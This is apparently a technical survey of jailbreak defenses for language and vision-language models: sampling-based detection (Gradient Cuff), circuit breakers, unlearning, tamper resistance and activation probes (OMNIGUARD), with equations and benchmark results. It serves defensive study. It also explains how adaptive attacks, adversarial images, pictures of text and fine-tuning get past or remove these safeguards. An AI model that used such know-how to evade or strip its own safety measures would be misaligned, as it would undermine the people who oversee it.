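### How Gradient Cuff samples its way to a gradient

Because language models choose tokens partly at random, a model may refuse a harmful prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Hu and colleagues define the refusal loss of a prompt x as

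φ(x) = 1 − p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the model refuses. Despite the name, the refusal loss is high when the model usually complies. To estimate it, the defender samples N replies and computes

f(x) = 1 − (1/N) · Σ Yᵢ,

where Yᵢ is 1 if reply i contains a refusal phrase and 0 otherwise.

Gradient Cuff applies two thresholds. It first rejects the prompt if f(x) is below 0.5, which means that more than half of the replies were refusals. If the prompt passes, Gradient Cuff estimates how sharply the refusal loss changes when the prompt's embeddings change slightly. Embeddings here are the vectors the model looks up for the prompt's tokens. The defender draws P random vectors u₁ to u_P, adds a small multiple of one of them to every token's embedding, and samples another N replies. After doing this for each vector, the defender computes

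g(x) = Σ [(f(e + μuᵢ) − f(e)) / μ] · uᵢ, summed from i = 1 to P,

where e stands for the original embeddings and μ = 0.02 sets the size of the change. If the length of g(x) is above a second threshold t, Gradient Cuff rejects the prompt. The defender chooses t by running the method on harmless queries, so that it refuses no more than a set share of them, such as 5%.

Suppose the shop's model refuses a disguised question about the murderer in two of ten replies. Then f = 0.8, and the question passes the first check. With one set of altered embeddings, the model refuses in six of ten replies, so f = 0.4 and the difference divided by μ is −20. That vector adds −20u to the total. The model never refuses an ordinary question about opening hours, with or without the alterations, so all the differences are zero and g is zero.

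The method samples N replies to the original prompt and N for each of the P alterations, for a total of

N + N · P = N(P + 1).

Hu and colleagues used N = P = 10, which gives 10 · 11 = 110 generations. A prompt that fails the first check takes only ten, so the prompts that need all 110 come mainly from harmless users. In one of their measurements, ten times as many queries took only 1.3 times as long when they ran in parallel.

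A large estimate doesn't always mean a steep slope. If a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, two sets of ten replies will often differ by one or two refusals by chance, even with identical embeddings. A difference of one refusal in ten, or 0.1, becomes 5 after dividing by 0.02. The second check may therefore partly detect that the model refuses the prompt only some of the time, which could still be a useful sign of a jailbreak. Hu and colleagues show that the error shrinks as N and P grow, but larger values require more generations.

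Their main tests used 100 harmful requests, six kinds of attack and 100 harmless queries. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused.

| Defense | Llama 2, attacks | Llama 2, harmless | Vicuna, attacks | Vicuna, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff, first check only | 69.8 | 1.2 | 29.6 | 0.8 |
| Gradient Cuff, both checks | 88.3 | 2.2 | 74.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 76.0 | 4.0 | 77.3 | 4.0 |

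The second check helped most on Vicuna, which seldom refused attacks on its own. Even there, Llama Guard 2 did slightly better on attacks at a similar false positive rate, and it needs no access to the protected model. On Vicuna, a perplexity filter reached only 40% and SmoothLLM 41%.

Hu and colleagues also adapted three attacks to the defense. On Vicuna, the refusal rate fell from 69% to 36% for PAIR but hardly changed for GCG or for TAP, which, like PAIR, rewords requests with a language model. On Llama 2, the largest drop was from 95% to 90%, for TAP.

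### Why Gradient Cuff is not a black-box defense

Gradient Cuff never computes gradients, although *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* groups it with GradSafe under "gradient analysis". Its refusal loss depends on sampling text and searching it for phrases, and neither step is differentiable. It instead compares the loss at nearby points, a technique researchers often use on systems whose internals they can't see. It needs no backward pass and uses only the text of the model's replies.

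Gradient Cuff can't be run through an API that accepts only text, because it adds random vectors to token embeddings. Adding one to the embedding of "murderer", for example, almost always produces a vector that belongs to no token, so it can't be sent as text. Services that sell embeddings for search don't solve this, because a chat model doesn't take those vectors as input.

Gradient Cuff requires the defender to read and replace the embeddings that enter the model's first layer, which is an unusual kind of access. Hu and colleagues assume that the defender has the weights and internal representations, and say that the developer of a closed model could deploy the method. In principle, an interface that accepted altered embeddings would be enough, even if the weights stayed secret. SmoothLLM also samples replies to altered prompts, but it changes characters, so it works through any text interface.

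### Results on newer attacks

Wang and colleagues tested all three detectors on Llama 3 in 2025. The table gives the percentage of attack prompts that each one let through.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | GradSafe | Gradient Cuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 62 | 77 | 14 |
| AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by trial and error | 100 | 4 | 2 |
| Jailbreaks collected from real users | 100 | 60 | 6 |
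| Harmful requests in Bengali | 100 | 92 | 15 |
| X-Teaming, which spreads a request over a conversation | 100 | 99 | 71 |
| Average of nine attacks | 96 | 64 | 27 |

GradSafe did much worse on these attacks than on undisguised requests. Its four reference prompts may be too few to represent attacks that look so different from one another.

Gradient Cuff's figures are inflated because its first check counts refusals that Llama 3 would have given anyway. A fairer measure is the share of attacks that led to a harmful answer, which averaged 23.7% without a defense, 23.9% with the perplexity filter, 22.4% with GradSafe and 14.8% with Gradient Cuff. GuardReasoner, a text guard model that screens prompts without using Llama 3's internals, reduced it to 13.5%. In this comparison, defenses with access to embeddings or gradients did not protect better than a good separate guard.

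Gradient Cuff also had the highest false positive rate on ordinary instructions, 8.3%, and was among the slowest methods, along with GuardReasoner. GradSafe used more memory than any method except GuardReasoner. The perplexity filter was fast but stopped almost no jailbreaks.

### Gradient detectors on images

GradSafe can in principle handle images, because it computes its loss on the text response "Sure", and that loss has a gradient whether the prompt consists of text tokens, image vectors or both. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes a version adapted for images that uses two safe and two unsafe reference prompts and the same gap threshold of 1.

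*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared the trained version of GradSafe with a newer detector, LoD, on five attacks that use images. It measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. LoD's average AUROC was 17% higher than GradSafe's on one model and 5% higher on another.

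The averages hide a large failure by GradSafe on UMK, an attack that alters an image and adds an optimized piece of text. On the first model, the two detectors tied on another attack, but LoD's score on UMK was about 18 times GradSafe's. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, GradSafe must have scored below 0.06. If that figure is right, it rated nearly all of these attacks as safer than harmless inputs. On the second model, the gap on UMK was only 3.5%, so the problem may depend on the model or on how the classifier was trained. More generally, *JailDAM* (2025) points out that detectors that compare an input with known safe and unsafe examples may not recognize kinds of attack missing from those examples.

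The same calculation would work on a spoken question, since an audio encoder also produces vectors, but these tests used images and didn't measure how well it detects harmful speech. Detectors that read activations, such as OMNIGUARD, don't need a backward pass and have also been tested on speech.

### What a customer of a hosted model can run

OpenAI's API can return token probabilities, but support varies by model and setting. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that was active in March 2026, users reported tests with the models' reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1 returned the probability of each token in its reply and of up to five alternatives. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but often gave errors when users requested two or more alternatives. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but not from GPT-5.4 mini.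 According to an error message one user quoted, token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

In another thread on the same forum, a user reported that the probabilities came back empty when GPT-5.1 had to answer in a fixed data format. These results come from customers' tests, so OpenAI doesn't guarantee them, and they don't cover models newer than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 had the most dependable support in these tests, but OpenAI's documentation lists it as deprecated, with a shutdown date of April 1, 2027.

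Even full support would not help much with the defenses above. The probabilities in these tests are for the reply's tokens, but a perplexity filter needs them for the prompt's tokens, and SafeDecoding has to change probabilities rather than read them.

| Defense | What it needs from the protected model | Can an outside customer with text access run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, separate small model | Nothing beyond the prompt's text | Yes |
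| Perplexity filter, protected model's own probabilities | Probabilities for the prompt's tokens | No, if the API covers only the reply |
| SafeDecoding | Control of next-token probabilities, and weights to train a copy | No |
| GradSafe on the protected model | Weights and a backward pass | No |
| GradSafe on a separate open-weight model | Nothing beyond the prompt's text | Yes |
| Gradient Cuff | Reading and replacing token embeddings | No |

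The company that hosts the model, or anyone running an open-weight model on their own server, can use every defense in the table. An outside customer can use only two of them, in both cases by running a second model as a filter. One misses fluent jailbreaks, and the other let through most of the attacks in Wang and colleagues' tests, so a customer who can run a second model would probably do better with a guard model.

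## Circuit breakers: defenses that change the model's weights

A defender who can change the model's weights can build the defense into the model, so that nobody can simply leave it out as they could a separate filter. Ordinary safety training does this by teaching the model to refuse. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers, which instead disrupt the model's internal computation when it starts to produce harmful content.

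A refusal usually comes at the start of a reply. If a jailbreak gets the model past that point, the model tends to keep answering, because the most likely continuation of a harmful answer is more of it. Attackers can phrase a harmful request in many ways, but the answers they want are much alike, so Zou and colleagues trained on the activations that accompany harmful answers instead of trying to anticipate every attack.

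### How the training works

The defender needs two sets of examples. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and replies, which Zou and colleagues generated with a language model that had no safety training. Some of these examples contain only the reply, because a request that the defended model already refuses may not produce the activations that the defender wants to change. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and prompts that test for excessive refusal. For Llama 3, it also includes refusals, so that the model can still refuse.

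The defender keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. Both read the same text, and the defender compares their activations at chosen layers. For a harmful text x, the loss is

L_harm = max(0, cos(h₀(x), h(x))),

where h₀ stands for the original model's activations, h for those of the model in training, and cos for cosine similarity. The loss is 1 if the activations still point in their original direction and 0 if they are at right angles to it. For example, if the original activations were (3, 4), the new activations (4, −3) would give a loss of zero, because 3 · 4 + 4 · (−3) = 0. Turning them further would bring no extra benefit.

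For a harmless text y, the loss is the distance between the two sets of activations,

L_retain = ‖h₀(y) − h(y)‖,

which is zero only if nothing has changed. At step t of T, the total loss is

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_harm + α(t/2T) · L_retain.

Zou and colleagues used α = 10 for Llama 3. During training, the weight on disrupting the harmful activations therefore falls from 10 to 5, while the weight on preserving the harmless ones rises from 0 to 5.

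For the detective novel, the circuit breaker set would contain replies that name the gardener as the murderer, and the retain set replies about other books and about gardening. A jailbreak might still get the trained model to begin "The murderer is", but the activations after that should no longer lead it to name the gardener. The reply may turn into nonsense rather than a polite refusal, which is presumably why Zou and colleagues counted refusals by perplexity as well as by refusal phrases.

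### Installing the defense and running it

To install circuit breakers, the defender must read activations, compute gradients and change weights. Zou and colleagues trained small add-on matrices called LoRA adapters, which uses fewer computing resources than adjusting every weight. Training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one GPU for each of their two text models.

Once the weights have been changed, running the model doesn't require extra queries, a second model or access to its activations, so a developer can serve it through an ordinary API. Customers of a hosted model can't add circuit breakers because they don't have access to the weights.

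Some developers fine-tune a hosted model on examples customers upload. This probably wouldn't be enough to add circuit breakers, because such services normally train a model to imitate example replies, while the circuit breaker loss compares activations.

| Who | Can install circuit breakers? | Can train them away? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | Yes | Yes |
| Customer with text access | No | No |
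| Customer with a fine-tuning service | Probably not | Possibly, depending on the service's checks |
| Anyone who has an open-weight model | Yes | Yes |

### The original results on text

The table gives attack success rates in percent on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The adversarially trained model is a version of Mistral trained to resist the GCG attack.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral, adversarial training | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
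|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Translation into other languages | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Attacker alters the input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

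Adversarial training did slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it was designed for, but barely helped against PAIR. Circuit breakers lowered the success rate of every attack in the table. The rate dropped by a large amount when the attacker writes the start of the reply, which fits the reasoning behind the method, since this attack skips the point at which a model would normally refuse.

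Circuit breakers made the models somewhat less useful for ordinary requests. Mistral's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, fell from 7.60 to 7.53 with circuit breakers, while the adversarially trained version scored 6.00. On 500 harmless requests from real users, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. For a service that receives a million harmless requests a day, the increase for Llama 3 would mean about 40,000 more refusals daily.

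Zou and colleagues describe the method as independent of the attack, but its protection still depends on the kinds of harm used in training. When they trained separate models on six categories of harm, each did best on requests close to its training data. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities in general, carried over to other categories better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

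The circuit breakers paper also tested probes, which leave the model's weights unchanged. The probes were trained on the same examples and stopped the reply if any token looked harmful. Across five tests on Mistral, the better probe let through 14.3% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers. The attacks in these tests did not target the probe, so the comparison may overstate how well it works.

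### A vision-language model under altered images

Zou and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, an open vision-language model. They changed only the language model and left the image encoder and projector frozen. They alternated between training on text and training on examples with images. To make the image examples, they took everyday photographs, had one model describe them, and had another write harmful requests and replies about the descriptions.

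The test used 133 harmful requests with images. In the attacked version, the attacker used the model's gradients to adjust the pixels until the model was likely to begin its reply by agreeing. No color value changed by more than 32 out of 255, which is four times the limit for the slight changes in Chi and colleagues' tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision. People labeled the replies, and the table gives the percentage of requests that the model complied with.

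| Images | No defense | Safety instruction | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77.4 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| Altered | 91.0 | 96.2 | 14.3 |

The safety instruction worked fairly well until the attacker altered the images, and then it gave no protection. Circuit breakers still stopped most of the attacks, and the model's scores on two tests of visual ability stayed within half a point of the original. This was impressive for 2024, because defenses that made image classifiers robust in this way had usually made them much less accurate.

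But the attacker tried to make the model start its reply by agreeing, which is the usual goal against an undefended model, and did not design the images to avoid triggering the circuit breakers. The training also included images, so the result doesn't show whether training on text alone would have been enough.

### Unlearning on text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested that possibility with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or behavior from a model. They minimized

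L = −0.5 · L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep.

L_harm is the model's loss on a harmful reply. It enters with a minus sign, so training makes that reply less likely. L_refuse is the loss on a reply such as "I cannot assist with this" to the same request. L_keep discourages other changes and is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and new models' predictions on harmless inputs.

The text version used only examples without images. Chakraborty and colleagues changed only the language model inside LLaVA, then tested the whole system on attacks that use images. For comparison, they ran unlearning on FigStep, a small set of pictures that contain harmful written requests. They also trained two versions only to imitate refusals, one on FigStep and one on JailBreakV, a varied set of attacks. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B in percent, as judged by Llama Guard.

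| Training | "Jailbreak in Pieces" image attacks | Varied image attacks | Training time in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 37.5 | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 28.5 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
| Imitating refusals, FigStep images | 61.1 | 38.2 | 13.7 |
| Imitating refusals, varied images | 7.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 |

On the newer LLaVA-1.6, unlearning on text lowered the two rates from 54.9% to 2.1% and from 40.7% to 1.6%. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about pictures stayed at about 68%, but its answers to ordinary text questions got worse by one measure, a reward model's score, which fell from 0.49 to 0.31.

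Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that unlearning with images brought no added benefit. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because their image unlearning used only one small set of pictures, all of one type, and they attribute its weaker results to poor coverage. Training the model to imitate refusals on varied images did almost as well as unlearning on text, so the variety of harmful examples may have mattered more than whether they were text or images.

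The saving in computation is clearer. Training on text took about one sixth as long on the same GPU, and it didn't require collecting harmful images.

### When a change to the language model covers images

LLaVA's language model processes images and text through the same layers, so a change that acts on harmful replies can work whether the question arrives as an image or as text. If the reader photographs a handwritten question about the murderer and the model starts to name the gardener, the activations for those words should resemble the ones from training.

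A change to the weights that acts on harmful requests is less dependable than one that acts on replies, because the altered part of the language model may not respond to a picture whose vectors are too unlike those of typed text. A change that acts on replies can also fail, since a bare "Yes" to a question about a circled name may look nothing like the harmful replies in the training set.

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the transfer in both directions, using the same three-part loss as Chakraborty and colleagues. They used three older open models that combine images and text in different ways: LLaVA-1.5 uses a simple projector, InstructBLIP first condenses the image with a component called a Q-Former, and IDEFICS has additional layers inside the language model that draw on the image.

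On LLaVA, harmful images succeeded 0.4% of the time after unlearning on text, while harmful text succeeded 13.9% of the time after unlearning on images. Transfer varied between the three designs, and Balaji and colleagues identify how a model combines images and text as the main structural cause.

The protection was much weaker when the attacker presented the harmful request as text in an image. This attack restored as much as 58% to 69% of the behavior that unlearning had suppressed, and it needed only ordinary queries. Balaji and colleagues conclude that the unlearning mostly changed when the model refuses and left the harmful knowledge in place.

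Chakraborty and colleagues had found low attack success rates on a set that included some pictures of writing among several types of attack. Balaji and colleagues tested only pictures of writing and measured how much suppressed behavior returned, so the two results are less contradictory than they look. A developer who relies on text-only unlearning should still test it specifically on pictures of writing.

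To improve transfer between modalities, Balaji and colleagues estimate which blocks of layers affect it most and concentrate the unlearning there. They need a few examples in the other modality to choose the blocks, but don't train on them. When LLaVA was trained on images, this reduced the success rate of harmful text from 13.9% to 1.4%.

Results differ for factual knowledge. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) finds that unlearning with images and text together carries over to text questions better than text-only unlearning does to questions with images. For every method it tested, models forgot less in other modalities than in the one used for training, so a developer who tests only with text will overestimate how much the model has forgotten.

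*Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) suggests one way to reconcile these findings. In its experiments, unlearning affected both modalities about equally when done in the modality where the model first learned a fact, and unequally otherwise. A language model learns much of its harmful knowledge from text, before developers attach an encoder, which might explain why text-only unlearning did well in the safety tests. Text-only unlearning would be less effective for facts the model learned from pictures.

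Training on a mix of text and images may work better than training on either alone. In *Words Before Pixels*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took unsafe requests that included images and wrote a text-only version of each, with a description in place of the image. They then ran unlearning on LLaVA-1.5-7B with different mixtures of the two versions and gave each result a combined score for removing unsafe behavior and keeping useful behavior.

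| Unlearning examples | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Images with text only | 0.524 |
| Text only | 0.575 |
| Best random mixture | 0.826 |
| Mixture chosen using gradients | 0.847 |

Most of the gain came from mixing, since choosing the examples carefully added only 0.021 to the best random mixture. Yao and colleagues found that text suppressed unsafe behavior more effectively than images alone, but training only on text could make the model worse at basing its answers on images.

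The mixtures still damaged the model's useful behavior. With a mixture of 1,000 text examples and 500 examples with images, the model refused or gave irrelevant answers to 97.5% of unsafe requests. A mixture with 500 of each preserved more of that useful behavior, but the model still refused or gave irrelevant answers to 16.8% of safe requests.

### Adaptive tests and the cost of an attack

Schwinn and Geisler reported within months, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), that the original paper's tests had overestimated the defense's robustness to attackers with access to the model's internals. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to each of twelve defenses, including circuit breakers, and reported success rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

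The narrower scope of Zou and colleagues' claims probably doesn't explain the difference in results. They limited their claims to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce, but Nasr and colleagues tested jailbreak defenses on HarmBench, the same benchmark that Zou and colleagues had used. Zou and colleagues also called an attacker who can alter input embeddings "unrealistically strong", which is fair when attackers can use the model only through a text API.

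Cost is a better argument for the defenders. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could fail rather than how hard it was to defeat. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) separates these two questions and proposes measuring the risk of a jailbreak as a function of the computation an attacker spends. *TRACE* (2026) reduces the idea to a ratio. If an attacker spends an average budget b on each harmful request and has a success rate ASR, the cost of one success is

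c = b / ASR,

and a defense's strength is c with the defense divided by c without it.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker makes an average of 5 attempts per request on an undefended model and succeeds on half the requests, which is 5 / 0.5 = 10 attempts per success. On the defended model, the attacker makes an average of 180 attempts per request and succeeds on 90% of requests, which is 180 / 0.9 = 200 attempts per success. The defense fails on most requests, but the attacker needs 20 times as many attempts per success. The attack success rate alone doesn't measure this increase.

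Making jailbreaks harder to find helps protect a hosted model, since the developer may notice hundreds of failed attempts and block the account. It helps less if one jailbreak works for many requests, because the attacker then has to search only once. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) accounts for this by estimating the dollar cost of finding a reusable jailbreak for each model and type of harm.

Nasr and colleagues also argue that a defense shouldn't count as computationally secure if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in a day. That standard is reasonable for preventing a catastrophe, but a shop that wants to keep a novel's ending secret could accept a much weaker defense.

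### Training the protection away

None of this requires the attacker to change the model, but someone who has the weights can change it, using the same kinds of gradients that the defender used. Circuit breakers redirect the activations for harmful content but don't remove everything the model learned about it, so further training may restore the old behavior. Installing them took 20 minutes on one GPU, and there is little reason to expect removing them to take much longer. For Mistral and Llama 3, an attacker can skip this step by downloading the original versions, which don't have circuit breakers.

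Research on tamper resistance tries to make a model's safety survive tampering, which includes fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights, removing parts of the model, and steering its activations while it runs. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines five defenses, including TAR and SEAM, which are designed specifically to resist harmful fine-tuning. Earlier studies had found these two brittle when an attacker slightly varied the fine-tuning. Both defenses also assume that an attacker has to train the harmful ability into the model, so they may not protect against methods that bring out an ability it already has. Adding another method, ART, to TAR made it relatively more robust, but the paper's overall finding is that simple attacks still work.

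Such defenses are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks, assumptions and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of evaluation and offers a common set of tests, which it applies to 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. The tests include fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken a model's safety even if the person doing it doesn't intend to.

Another approach is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of just unlocking it. Models trained on the filtered data seem to have withstood more adversarial fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried on their own defenses, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different models, data and training settings. Filtering requires control over pretraining, so a company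 that downloads a finished model can't use this defense.

Resistance to a large number of training steps can be less reassuring than it sounds, because even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out. As far as its authors know, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it against adversarial fine-tuning before release. A company considering any other such model can't learn from the developer's report how much tampering the model's safety training would survive.

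## OMNIGUARD: detecting harmful text, images and speech from internal activations

A defender who can read a model's activations can train a probe to detect harmful requests, without the retraining that circuit breakers require. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) builds such probes for text, images and speech. It is unrelated to the OmniGuard guard model from Zhu, Wen and colleagues.

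If a model extracts the same meaning from a question in English, in Bengali and in a photograph, its activations at some layer should be similar in all three cases. A probe that reads this layer might then detect harmful requests in languages or formats that its training examples didn't include.

### Choosing a layer with the U-Score

To find the layer, Verma and colleagues give the model N pairs of matching items, such as English sentences and their translations. At each layer, they average the activations over an item's tokens to get one vector per item. They then compute the Universality Score, or U-Score,

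U = (1/N) · Σ cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − (1/(N(N − 1))) · Σ cos(eᵢ, lⱼ), with i ≠ j in the second sum,

where eᵢ is the vector for English sentence i, lᵢ is the vector for its translation, and cos is cosine similarity. The score is the average similarity of matched pairs minus that of unmatched pairs.

Suppose there are two sentences, "Who is the murderer?" and "Where is the library?", each with a French translation. The similarities below are invented.

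| Pair | Early layer | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Murderer question, English and French | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Library question, English and French | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| English murderer question, French library question | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| English library question, French murderer question | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| U-Score | 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03 | 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 |

The translations are more alike at the early layer, but so are the unrelated sentences, so similarity at that layer is a weak sign of shared meaning. The U-Score is higher at the middle layer.

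The matched pairs are pictures and captions for images, and recordings and transcripts for speech. After choosing a layer of the model, Verma and colleagues train a small neural network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units on that layer's activations. They leave the original model unchanged.

| | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that the probe reads | Llama 3.3 70B | Molmo-7B | LLaMA-Omni 8B |
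| Layer with the highest U-Score | 57 of 81 | 22 of 28 | 21 of 32 |
| Training examples | 2,800 prompts, half of them harmful, in 37 languages and ciphers | 3,024 harmful and 517 harmless image-text pairs | The English text prompts, read aloud by a speech synthesizer |

On four text datasets, the classifier averaged 73.4% accuracy with layer 57, which the U-Score selected, compared with 68.3% with layer 75, 64.4% with layer 10 and 59% with the last layer. This supports using the U-Score, but a comparison with only three other layers can't show that it finds the best one.

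### Accuracy by language and kind of input

Verma and colleagues report about 86% accuracy across 53 natural languages, 73.06% across 20 ciphers, 88.31% on images and 93.09% on speech. The table compares the text results with those of two guard models. The figures for AegisGuard are for the stricter of its two settings.

| Detector | Widely used languages | Less common languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
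| OMNIGUARD | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |

OMNIGUARD led only on the less common languages. PolyGuard was more accurate on widely used ones, and AegisGuard on ciphers.

The image score is an average over 11 datasets. OMNIGUARD scored between 89% and 100% on ten of them, including pictures of mirrored and rotated writing, but only 0.4% on the other, which contained pictures of base64-encoded text. Verma and colleagues warn that the probe may fail when the underlying model doesn't understand an input. In that case the model probably can't carry out the request either, so the failure on base64 may be less dangerous than it looks.

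OMNIGUARD's accuracy on speech ranged from 82% to 99% across nine datasets. The same synthesizer produced the training examples and at least five of the test sets, so the results are weak evidence of how well it handles real accents, background noise or mumbled speech.

### How many of the tests include harmless requests

Most of the datasets in the OMNIGUARD paper seem to contain only harmful requests, so a detector that flags everything would score 100% on them. The HarmBench classifier, one of the detectors compared, flagged almost nothing. It scored below 0.3% on nine of the 13 text datasets and between 39% and 50% on the other four, which suggests that only those four contain a substantial share of harmless items. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results.

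| Detector | Nine datasets, apparently all harmful | Four mixed datasets |
|---|---|---|
| OMNIGUARD | 90.9% | 73.4% |
| AegisGuard, stricter setting | 86.0% | 67.8% |
| PolyGuard | 73.4% | 75.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.1% | 46.9% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | About 53% |

OMNIGUARD's overall lead over PolyGuard comes entirely from the first group. PolyGuard was slightly more accurate on each of the four mixed datasets.

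The OMNIGUARD paper doesn't report a false positive rate. If the detector caught 91% of the harmful items in the mixed datasets, it must have flagged about 46% of the harmless ones to reach 73.4% accuracy. The true rate may well be lower, because the mixed datasets contain toxic comments and tweets, and the probe may catch a smaller share of those than of harmful requests. Anyone deploying the detector responsibly would need to measure its false positive rate first.

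All 11 image datasets appear to contain only harmful requests, so the results don't measure how many ordinary photographs the probe would flag. Only one of the nine speech datasets appears to mix harmful and harmless requests, and accuracy is lowest on that one, at 82%.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the last layer of several models to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but their accuracy fell to between 0% and 43% on harmful prompts from other datasets.

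To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each prompt but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts, but they classified most of them correctly after a language model had reworded the sentences. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process (a running program). A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original datasets. The probes seem to have learned typical phrasing and vocabulary more than harmfulness.

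OMNIGUARD's text classifier has some protection against this problem, because its harmful and harmless training prompts come from the same dataset. The image classifier has less, because its harmful examples come from two attack datasets, while all 517 harmless examples come from a general test of visual ability. It could do well in training by learning to recognize examples from that test.

The same problem may affect a result on harmful requests disguised as computer code. OMNIGUARD's accuracy rose from about 50%, no better than guessing, to nearly 100% after fewer than five examples. The harmful requests came from one dataset and the harmless items, online comments, came from another, so the classifier may have learned from a few examples to tell the datasets apart.

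Probes can do better than this on text. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks, using the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. F1 falls when a detector raises false alarms, so these scores are more informative than accuracy on harmful prompts alone. The paper tested one model and left other modalities and attacks on the probe to future work.

### One method, three separate probes

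Each of OMNIGUARD's three classifiers uses activations from a different model and was trained on examples in the modality it screens. The study therefore shows that one method can produce detectors for text, images and speech, but not that a detector trained on text would work unchanged on images. A researcher could test this by training a classifier on Molmo's activations for typed requests and running it on photographs of the same requests.

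Verma and colleagues did run a test of this kind between languages. On languages and ciphers absent from the training data, OMNIGUARD averaged 81.9%, compared with 75.1% for a version of PolyGuard retrained on the same 37 languages. As in the earlier comparison, most of the test datasets contain only harmful requests.

Applying a text probe to images may be harder. A high U-Score means a picture and its caption have similar activations, but the feature that separates harmful from harmless requests could still differ between images and text. Activations for harmful and harmless text diverge in layers 9 to 20 of Llama 3.2 Vision, but *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) found no significant divergence in those layers for harmful images.

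*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Explicitly harmful text reliably activated computation linked to refusal, but risky combinations of image and text often didn't. When the researchers added the average difference between the two sets of activations to the models' activations for risky combinations, the models became more likely to refuse. The effect on harmless inputs was smaller.

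Examples from modalities other than text seem to help. *SGM* (2025) compared two adjustments to a vision-language model's internal computation that suppress harmful content. The one learned from text alone preserved 78.7% of the model's score on a general visual test, while the one calibrated on images with text preserved 92.9%. *SafeNexus* (2026) identified safety-related neurons in one model that text, images and audio all activate. Training strengthened their initially weak responses and also made video attacks less successful, although the training data contained no video. A single probe for several modalities therefore looks feasible, but text examples alone may not be enough to train it.

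### The speed advantage and who can use it

Verma and colleagues report that OMNIGUARD is about 120 times as fast as the fastest guard model they tested. On a standard set of harmful requests, its classifier took 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 seconds for DuoGuard and 87.25 seconds for Llama Guard 3. The 0.04 seconds exclude the time the large model takes to compute the activations, because the model has to process the prompt anyway to answer it.

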